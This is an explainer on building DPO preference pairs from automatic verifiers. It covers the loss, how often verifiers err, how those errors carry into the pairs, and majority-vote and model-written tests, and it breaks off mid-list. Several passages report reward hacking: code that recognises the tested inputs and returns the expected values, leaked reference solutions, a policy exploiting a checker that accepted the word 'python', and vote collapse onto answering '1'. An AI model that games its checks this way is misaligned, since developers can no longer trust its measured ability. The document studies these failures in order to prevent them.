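# Building preference pairs for DPO from verifier results during iterative generation

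## What preference pairs, DPO and verifiers are

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two outputs, and training makes the preferred output more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for comparisons made by people. Where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, the comparisons can come from the model's own outputs. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check passes or fails each attempt, and each training example pairs an attempt that passed, as the preferred output, with one that failed.

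Take a question from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems that Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used for such training in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half that number in May; what is the total? Suppose a model answers four times, with some randomness in the sampling so that the outputs differ:

- Output A halves 48, adds the resulting 24 to 48 and ends with 72.
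- Output B halves 48 and stops at 24.
- Output C doubles 48 instead of halving it and ends with 144.
- Output D multiplies 48 by one and a half and ends with 72.

A short program extracts the last number in each output and compares it with the known answer, 72. A and D pass, and B and C fail. One preference pair consists of the question, A as the chosen output and B as the rejected one. These four outputs allow four such pairs, since either passing output can be paired with either failing one. If all four had passed or all four had failed, there would be no pairs.

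The program in this example is a verifier, meaning any automatic check that passes, fails or scores an output. Other examples are unit tests that run a piece of code, a proof checker, or a second model acting as judge. A verifier can miss errors in anything it doesn't check. Here, a muddled argument that happened to end in 72 would also pass and enter the data as an example to imitate. *Q-Reflector* (2026) acknowledges this limit for pairs built from a model's verdicts on screenshots taken before and after an action, where a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

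### The loss and its gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$.

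DPO involves two policies. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The other is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood when training began. For any output $y$, the log-ratio

$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

compares its probability now with its probability under the reference policy. It is positive if the output has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, depends on the two outputs of a pair only through their log-ratios:

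$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") output, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") output, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The logarithms are natural. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

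Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times the log-ratio the implicit reward of an output. The margin is the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

When training begins, the two policies are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss for every pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose A later has a log-ratio of +0.5 and B has one of −1.5. A is then about 1.65 times as probable as under the reference policy, and B about 0.22 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2$. Since $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.550$, the loss has fallen to about 0.598.

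Only the difference between the log-ratios enters the loss, so log-ratios of −1 and −3 would give the same 0.598, although A would then have lost almost two thirds of its probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss against both probabilities and shows that pushing the rejected output's probability towards zero brings the loss to its lowest level, whatever happens to the chosen output. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, DPO often lowers both probabilities, the rejected one further. A fall in the chosen output's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement.

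The gradient gives the direction and size of each training update. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket at the end pushes the chosen output's log-probability up and the rejected output's down. The $\sigma$ in front is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start. For A and B, after the changes above, it is $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.450$. It would be 0.550 if the margin were -0.2 instead of 0.2, and 0.12 if the margin were 2. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore count for more than pairs it already orders correctly. This order is relative to the reference policy, so B may still be the likelier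 output in absolute terms.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, only raising the log-probability of preferred outputs and lowering that of the others. The resulting model wrote the same word over and over on summarisation prompts.

### What the reference policy and beta do

Both come from the problem that DPO solves indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an output. They then search for the policy that maximises

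$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. So $\beta$ is the price of moving. The best policy for this objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the relation around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

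$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

with $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $Z(x)$ for the rescaling factor. They then inserted this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice in which the first of two outputs wins with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss, and training needs no separate reward model.

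A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. To reach a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 4 when it is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and 0.1 also appears in later work with verifiers. But the pull towards the reference policy is weaker than the derivation suggests. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it holds at the optimum of the loss and does not actively restrain the model before it gets there.

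Verifier results also fit the Bradley–Terry model awkwardly. Under that model, a pass with a reward of 1 beats a failure with a reward of 0 about 73% of the time, but in pairs built from a verifier the pass always wins. No finite reward margin gives a probability of 100%, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, though by less and less. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO's tendency to overfit to such deterministic preferences, and a variant, identity preference optimisation, that aims for a fixed margin instead.

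### Rounds and revisions

"Iteration" has two meanings in this field. In the first, a developer generates outputs with the current model, builds pairs from them, trains the model on those pairs, and repeats the process with the trained model. Each cycle is a round. Pang and colleagues use "iteration" in this sense, and in each round they use the previous round's model as the reference policy.

In the second meaning, the model retries a single task after seeing its failed attempt and whatever the verifier reported. For Natalia's clips, it might receive output B and the message that 24 is wrong, and then answer 72. The new attempt is a revision. Revising changes only the model's input, whereas a round changes its parameters. A developer can easily combine the two by letting the model revise its failures, pairing each successful revision with the attempt it corrects, training on those pairs,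 and calling the whole cycle a round.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

An output is on-policy if the current model generated it, and off-policy if it came from another source, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a textbook's worked solutions. Output A is on-policy when the model writes it, but it becomes off-policy as training proceeds because each update changes the model slightly.

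Papers define "on-policy" more or less strictly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from the model in training or from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy). *P²-DPO* (2026) is much looser and requires only that the reference policy give the output a non-trivial probability, so text from another model can qualify. The stricter definition is more useful for building pairs because it lets you tell when the data is out of date.

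The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the outputs, so a developer can mix outputs from different sources, even within a single pair. *LoV3D* (2026), a paper on a model that interprets series of brain scans, used an automatic verifier to score four candidate outputs per case and paired the best with the worst. When even the best scored below a threshold, the known correct response replaced it as the chosen output.

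*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies training by the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is offline if the developer never refreshes the model, fully online if the developer refreshes it at every update, and semi-online for anything in between.

Opinions differ on how much on-policy data matters. According to Lambert, experience with the Tülu 3 models in 2024 suggested that some outputs should come from the model being trained, so that the loss acts on text it tends to write. Under a later view, called delta learning, the contrast between chosen and rejected outputs matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen outputs from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected outputs from a 0.6-billion-parameter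 one.

### Why a verifier, and why pairs

Human comparisons cost money for every pair, and people disagree. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists avoiding this cost and subjectivity as the advantage of checkable rewards. The saving grows with each round of generation, because each round produces new outputs that people would otherwise have to label.

A reward model trained once on human comparisons could also label the pairs, but it only approximates human preferences, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts it with a fixed program, which returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute and is harder to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers left learned reward models out of training on reasoning tasks because, in large-scale runs, they had seen models raise their scores by exploiting such a reward (*DeepSeek-R1*,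 2025). Instead, they matched final answers in mathematics and ran test cases on code. This approach works only where a program can check the result, so it can't settle which of two condolence letters is kinder.

A developer with a verifier doesn't have to build pairs. The simplest alternative is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce its passing outputs and discards the rest. In the problem about Natalia's clips, it would train on A and D, and its loss would have no term to lower the probability of B or C.

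Online reinforcement learning does use the failures. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt from the current policy and scores them. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages, lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, and samples again. In the example, A and D would each have an advantage of +1, and B and C would each have an advantage of −1.

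| Method | Outputs it learns from | Treatment of failures | When sampling happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on passes | Passing outputs only | Discards them | Once, or once per round |
| DPO on verifier results | Pairs of a pass and a failure | Lowers them relative to the paired pass | Before training, once per round, or continually |
| GRPO | Whole groups with mixed results | Lowers them directly | Throughout training |

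The cleanest comparison of training with and without the failed outputs comes from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which studies a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Starting from the same model, fine-tuning on the chosen outputs alone brought marginal gains, while DPO on the full pairs brought much larger ones. However, this task is unusual and very different from checking arithmetic.

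Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with fine-tuning on samples that passed the verifier, using the same verifier and at most 100 prompts from a synthetic counting task for both. GRPO led by 8 to 11 percentage points on test problems. Three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. The rest of the gap cannot all be attributed to GRPO's use of failed samples, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry also notes that Xiong and colleagues found fine-tuning on passing samples competitive with GRPO when they resampled from the current policy at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems.

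## Choosing a verifier and estimating its errors

Every pair depends on a pass verdict and a fail verdict, and either can be wrong. A false pass puts a wrong output on the chosen side, and a false fail puts a correct output on the rejected side. Two rates describe a verifier: $s$, the share of correct outputs that pass, and $f$, the share of wrong outputs that pass. A perfect verifier would have $s = 1$ and $f = 0$.

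The most dependable verifiers check outputs against a ground truth, such as a known answer, a set of tests or the rules of a formal language. These verifiers differ a good deal in what a pass shows about the output.

### What a pass establishes

In answer matching, a program extracts the final answer, standardizes its format, compares it with a reference answer, and passes the output if the two agree. Correct answers in an unexpected form can fail at any of these steps. A wrong reference answer makes correct outputs fail and outputs that repeat the mistake pass.

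A muddled argument that ends in the right answer also passes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, count this as a false pass if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning. Multiple-choice questions produce many such passes. A random guess among four options passes a quarter of the time, so a policy that can solve 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest gets half of its passes by guessing. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training problems for this reason. They also removed problems that ask for a proof, which are hard to check by matching answers, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong.

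Successful compilation shows only that a program is well formed and, in a typed language, that its types are consistent. A function that returns zero for every input can still compile, so compilation is useful as a first filter but is weak evidence that an output should be the chosen one in a preference pair.

Unit tests run the code on particular inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so a pass establishes correct behaviour on those inputs only. A test that probes a single point can pass code that fails everywhere else. Tests can also be too strict, since a test tied to one particular fix can reject other valid fixes. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for coding agents, traces many of 179 wrong verdicts to tests written with a single implementation in mind.

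A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee. Its kernel, the small program that checks each step, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Most of the remaining risk is in the translation into formal statements. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, ranging from vacuous statements to unprovable ones. They also report that only 84.5% of acceptances were correct in a system that translated a model's answers into formal statements and then proved them.

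### Measured errors of maths checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets, generated outputs with several models and used GPT-4o to label each output as correct or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On outputs from a strong reasoning model, at least 98.8% of what the checkers accepted was correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct outputs, depending on the checker and the dataset. One wrongly rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. On general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct outputs. Wrong rejections became more common as the models got stronger, partly because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

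In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided the need for labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is a false fail. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify, the library that Lanchantin and colleagues used to build their pairs, accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the default configuration's failures. These percentages come from artificial rewrites, which models do not produce at the same rates, so they show where a checker is weak but do not predict $s$ in training.

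The same audit found a checker that passed wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of the outputs that fail a rule-based checker are actually correct, which is the most informative figure for building pairs. They generated four outputs for each of over 250,000 maths problems and collected 226,000 that had an answer in the required format but failed the checker. They counted a failed output as correct only if two other language models both said so, and a manual review of 200 such outputs found one mistake. 38.5% of the failed outputs were correct by this count, so a developer who drew rejected outputs from this pool would often train the model away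 from correct answers. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the output's answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

### Measured errors of unit tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended suite, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from a small coding model and ran both suites on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. Because this is a share of passes, it estimates the share of chosen outputs that would be wrong, not $f$.

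The extended tests can also be wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded in training for passing the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as extended tests that rejected correct code, supplied invalid inputs or hit time limits.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures $f$ directly. On average, 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all the original tests, and this fell to 2.11% once the developers added generated tests. However, on 134 of 257 problems, the generated tests rejected some solutions that should have passed.

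Verifier errors persist in larger programming tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches used to fine-tune an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tasks' tests. Rajan took 873 patches that differed from the reference fix and ran each one and its reference fix on new inputs. For 19.4% of the patches, the two behaved differently on a case that the task description covered. Some of these differences were harmless, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, which found this problem in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

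### Code written for the tests

Many false passes are honest attempts with a bug that the tests miss. Others satisfy the tests without attempting the task, for instance by recognising the tested inputs and returning the expected values. Rajan found such patches among the accepted training data. The environment can also reveal the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 environment repositories during one large training run. Some of those repositories had exposed reference solutions or the names of hidden tests to the model.

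False passes that come from exploiting the verifier are more dangerous than those from ordinary bugs because one trick can work on many tasks. In Zhang's experiment, the share of false passes stayed roughly flat over 400 steps of GRPO with the weak tests, and the resulting model was only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained with the extended tests. The wrong programs were varied, and the untrained models already produced similar errors. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted outputs containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

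Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and both experiments used online reinforcement learning, so neither measures the effect on DPO. But DPO also makes the features of chosen outputs more likely, and a trick that recurs in chosen outputs across many prompts is easy to learn. This also means that $f$ depends on which wrong outputs the current policy writes, not just on the verifier.

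### From verifier errors to pair errors

Let $p$ be the solve rate, the probability that one sampled attempt at a given prompt is correct. Each attempt then falls into one of four groups:

- correct and passed, with probability $ps$
- wrong and passed, with probability $(1-p)f$
- correct and failed, with probability $p(1-s)$
- wrong and failed, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$.

The chosen output comes from the passes, so

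$$P(\text{chosen is correct}) = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The rejected output comes from the failures, so

$$P(\text{rejected is wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-s)}$$

The developer can estimate the shares of four kinds of preference pair by multiplying the probability that the chosen output is correct or wrong by the probability that the rejected output is correct or wrong. This assumes that the attempts are independent samples, that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, and that the developer picks at random from the passes and from the failures. The intended pair prefers a correct output to a wrong one. A false pass alone produces a pair of two wrong outputs, and a false fail alone produces a pair of two correct outputs. A reversed pair, which prefers a wrong output to a correct one, requires both errors.

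Take a verifier with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. At a solve rate of 20%, the first formula gives $0.18/(0.18+0.04)$, or about 82%, and the second gives $0.76/(0.76+0.02)$, or about 97%. The same calculation at other solve rates gives the following shares:

| Solve rate | Right over wrong | Wrong over wrong | Right over right | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 79.7% | 17.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
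| 50% | 85.7% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 1.0% | 29.2% | 0.4% |

The same verifier gives far worse pairs on hard prompts. At a solve rate of 2%, only about 27% of chosen outputs are correct, because there are so many wrong attempts that even a 5% leak outnumbers the real solutions. Written as odds, the first formula shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{chosen is correct})}{P(\text{chosen is wrong})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

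Here $s/f$ is 18, so a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by 18, which raises odds of 1 to 49 only to 18 to 49. Below a solve rate of about 5.3%, most chosen outputs are wrong. A prompt that the model can't solve should give no pairs, but with this verifier, eight attempts would include at least one false pass about a third of the time.

On easy prompts, false fails cause the trouble. At a solve rate of 80%, nearly 30% of the pairs contain two correct outputs, and the model learns to prefer one over the other for whatever difference they have, which may be only a full stop. A checker with no false passes that accepted 90% of correct outputs would produce the 38.5% found by Xu and colleagues if the model solved about 86% of the problems.

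Reversed pairs stay rare throughout. Dividing their share by that of right-over-wrong pairs gives

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s(1-f)}$$

which doesn't contain $p$. It is about 1 in 171 for this verifier at every solve rate. Reversed pairs push directly against the developer's aim, but wrong-over-wrong pairs are the larger problem on hard prompts. Some of those may still be useful, since a program that fails only on an edge case is better than one that fails everywhere. The verdicts alone don't show which ones.

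The first formula also defines precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. A published precision therefore depends on the solve rate of the outputs used to measure it. If a checker with $s = 0.9$ has a precision of 99% on outputs of which 80% are correct, its $f$ is about 3.6%. On prompts with a solve rate of 2%, the same $s$ and $f$ would give a precision of only about 34%.

### When errors cluster by prompt

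The calculation uses the same $s$ and $f$ for every prompt, but with real verifiers these values vary between prompts. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. In Zhang's training runs, judged by the extended tests, 45.9% of passes were false on tasks that an earlier check had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Answer checkers show a similar pattern. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight outputs, each group from one prompt, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. At that correlation, eight outputs give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts rather than a shared answer format.

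The formulas still work for a single prompt with its own $s$ and $f$, but not for a set of prompts with averaged values. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, which still averages 0.05. With $s = 0.9$, a solve rate of 20% and one pair per prompt, about 93% of chosen outputs are correct overall, rather than the 82% calculated from the average $f$. On the prompts where $f$ is 0.5, only 31% are correct, and drawing more samples from those prompts doesn't raise that figure. Among Zhang's groups of eight that contained a pass, 12% to 14% had only false passes, again judged by the extended tests.

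Clustering makes false passes easier to find. Zhang ran a 16-sample check before any training, and its ranking of tasks had a correlation of 0.80 with their later share of false passes. A developer can use a stricter test suite in this way to find leaky prompts, then repair or drop them.

### Choices that reduce the errors

Estimating the error rates $s$ and $f$ requires independent evidence about the current policy's outputs, such as extra tests or a hand-checked sample, because passes and failures alone are not enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during this kind of training is, in general, insufficient to detect accepted errors.

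On hard prompts, stricter tests are usually worth using even if they reject some correct outputs. The tests added in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reduced $f$ from 8.27% to 2.11%. With $s = 0.9$ and a solve rate of 2%, that reduction would raise the share of chosen outputs that are correct from 18% to 47%. If the new tests also cut $s$ to 0.8, the share would still be 44%. New tests need checking too, since Rajan found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the reference patch. Running each new test on a known correct solution and discarding it if it fails takes little effort and removes this fault.

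A second option is to require two verifiers to agree. The developer takes chosen outputs only from those both accept and rejected outputs only from those both refuse, and drops the rest. If two verifiers with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ erred independently, about 87% of chosen outputs would be correct at a solve rate of 2%, up from 27% with one verifier. The real gain will be smaller because similar verifiers tend to fail on the same outputs, so two different kinds of verifier work better together than two string matchers.

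Huang and colleagues used a language model to recheck outputs that the rules rejected, and counted those it accepted as passes. This raised the share of correct outputs accepted by about three percentage points, but it also let in the model's false passes. A more cautious approach for preference pairs is to drop the outputs that the model would accept on recheck. This helps keep correct outputs out of the rejected side without adding false passes to the chosen side.

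Outputs that get no verdict should also be dropped. In Xin's audit of rewritten answers, one checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs, usually because it couldn't parse them, and all of those answers were correct. Software that records a crash or a timeout as a failure would label them all as rejected. A DPO pair needs only one chosen and one rejected output, so dropping some outputs wastes little more than the compute used to generate them.

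Format failures need their own category. An output that solves the problem but doesn't box its answer fails because the verifier can't find an answer to compare. Pairing it with a passing output teaches the model to box its answers. That may be worth teaching, but a developer who mixes such pairs with the rest can mistake better formatting for better mathematics. Xu and colleagues set aside outputs without a boxed answer before counting false fails, and developers can do the same when building pairs.

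Finally, a lone pass on a hard prompt deserves suspicion. The expected pass rate is $q = ps+(1-p)f$, so an observed pass rate gives a rough estimate of the solve rate:

$$p \approx \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

One pass in 16 attempts is a rate of 6.25%, barely above the 5% that false passes alone would produce in the worked example. The estimated solve rate is about 1.5%, which gives the pass only about a 21% chance of being correct. A single result is too noisy to show whether the output is correct, but the developer can sample more, apply a stricter check to that output, or leave the prompt out of the round.

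## Judging responses without a reference answer

Many tasks have no known answer or trusted tests, but a developer can still build pairs from a model's verdicts. The policy's most common answer can replace the reference answer, a model can write the missing tests, or a second model can score each output. With these methods, a single error can reverse a pair, putting a wrong output on the chosen side and a correct one on the rejected side. Such reversals were rare with the verifiers in the previous section because they required two separate errors.

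### Majority votes

To label outputs by majority vote, the developer samples several outputs for a prompt, extracts their final answers and treats the most common answer as correct. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the most common answer is 72, so the pairs are the same as they would be with the known answer. This works when the model's correct attempts give the same answer and its mistakes are spread over many different ones.

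In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built DPO pairs without reference answers by sampling eight outputs per maths problem. The chosen output had the most common answer, and the rejected output had the least common one. In the first round, they skipped any problem whose most common answer had less than half the votes. They also multiplied each pair's loss by the difference in votes divided by eight, so a pair with six votes against one has a weight of 5/8, and a pair with four against two has a weight of 1/4.

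The starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, solved 41.2% of GSM8K's test problems. Two rounds of training on preference pairs built from votes raised this to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for pairs built with the known answers and 50.1% for pairs ranked by an off-the-shelf reward model. However, the vote-trained model had some extra training data, since its second round included about 5,100 model-written problems.

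Majority votes can produce better preference pairs than known answers. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) compared the two for training a model to judge answers about images, and pairs from majority votes brought 8.6% and 9.5% more improvement on two benchmarks. Two suggested reasons are that voting makes usable pairs from more of the samples and that filtering by correctness still lets in verdicts with flawed reasoning.

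The minimum vote share matters because close votes are less reliable. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the chance that the majority answer is correct falls almost linearly as its number of votes falls.

### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. The model itself may favour a wrong answer, or it may favour the right one and the sample may happen to come out differently. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer to a prompt is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from that most probable answer. If only two answers are possible,

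$$P(\text{majority label is wrong}) = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

Drawing more samples reduces $V$, which is at most $e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$ with $m$ votes and a solve rate of $p$. It doesn't change $B$, however, and when $B$ is 1, reducing $V$ makes the label worse.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer. A vote of 33 goes wrong when 16 or fewer outputs are correct, which happens 87.9% of the time, although a single output would be wrong only 60% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of votes gives these chances of a wrong label:

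| Votes | Solve rate 40% | Solve rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 33 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong majority reverses every preference pair from that prompt. This is less of a problem with open-ended questions. A correct answer with a 30% share still wins a large vote if no single wrong answer has a larger share, and when a wrong answer wins, many of the pairs compare two wrong answers.

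The votes alone can't reveal $B$, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on labels that were nearly all wrong. The winning answer's share of the votes climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar collapse under online reinforcement learning, in which a small model came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so hard prompts carry the most risk.

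One precaution is to abstain when no answer clearly wins the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if the votes are concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the runner-up. This removes many labels that depend on which responses happened to be sampled, but it still accepts a wrong answer that most of the responses share.

The remedy of Wang and colleagues, PC-Dr.DPO (prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO), also targets only the luck of the sample. It draws 32 outputs per prompt, builds eight pairs from them and gives the pairs of one prompt unequal weights. Let $\nu$ be $\sigma$ of a pair's margin, which is the probability the current model gives to the pair's order, and let $\kappa$ be the winning answer's share of the votes. Each pair's weight is proportional to

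$$\nu^{1/T}, \qquad T = 2\kappa$$

For two pairs with $\nu$ of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 57% and 43% if the winner has 75% of the votes, and 69% and 31% if it has 25%. A weaker vote therefore shifts weight towards pairs that the model already orders as labelled. Since DPO updates the model less on such pairs, the whole update tends to be smaller. Each step uses the current model as the reference policy, so every pair starts with $\nu = 0.5$ and the weights are equal until the first parameter update of the step.

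PC-Dr.DPO also weights each output's vote by how much the last step raised that output's log-probability, and the answer with the largest total wins. Once all of a prompt's outputs give the same answer, it stores them. If a later vote on that prompt picks a different answer, it discards the new pairs and trains on the stored outputs.

The experiments compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other label-free methods on five models and six benchmarks. It matched or beat the best of them in 24 of the 30 settings. Those 24 include 18 wins, four ties, and two settings where every method collapsed. On AMC, a set of competition problems, PC-Dr.DPO raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 34.3% to 45.8%. Accuracy reached 42.0% when $T$ was the same for all prompts and 44.6% with ordinary vote counting. All the models trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers,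 so the scores don't measure performance on new questions.

### Tests written by a model

Code has no single final answer to vote on, because two correct programs can look entirely different. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a vote over the programs' outputs instead. A language model writes about ten test inputs for each problem. Several sampled programs run on each input, and the most common result becomes the expected output. The programs can come from a stronger model or from the policy itself.

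Many of the resulting tests are wrong. A known correct program agreed with only 62.7% of the tests when the policy supplied the programs, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o supplied them. A developer who demanded a full pass would therefore often find no program to use as the chosen response. Jiao and colleagues instead require the chosen program to pass at least half of the tests and its pass rate to exceed the rejected program's by more than 60 percentage points. The second condition is stricter, since a program with such a lead must pass more than 60% of the tests. Neither condition helps if most of the sampled programs share a bug, because the vote then makes the buggy output the expected one.

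The researchers compared these generated tests with the real ones on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model solved 15.4% of the test problems before DPO, 16.3% after DPO on pairs from the real tests, and 16.8% after DPO on pairs from its own tests. The generated tests were unreliable, but they probably did no worse because there were more of them. They numbered about ten per problem, compared with about five real ones, so fewer broken programs passed. In a variant that also scores unfinished solutions, the generated tests gave 17.4%. When the researchers limited them to at most the number of real tests for each problem, this fell to 14.8%, below the score before DPO.

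DSTC (direct preference learning with only self-generated tests and code) treats programs and tests as equally doubtful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, have the model write several programs and several tests for each instruction and run every program on every test. They then make four selections:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
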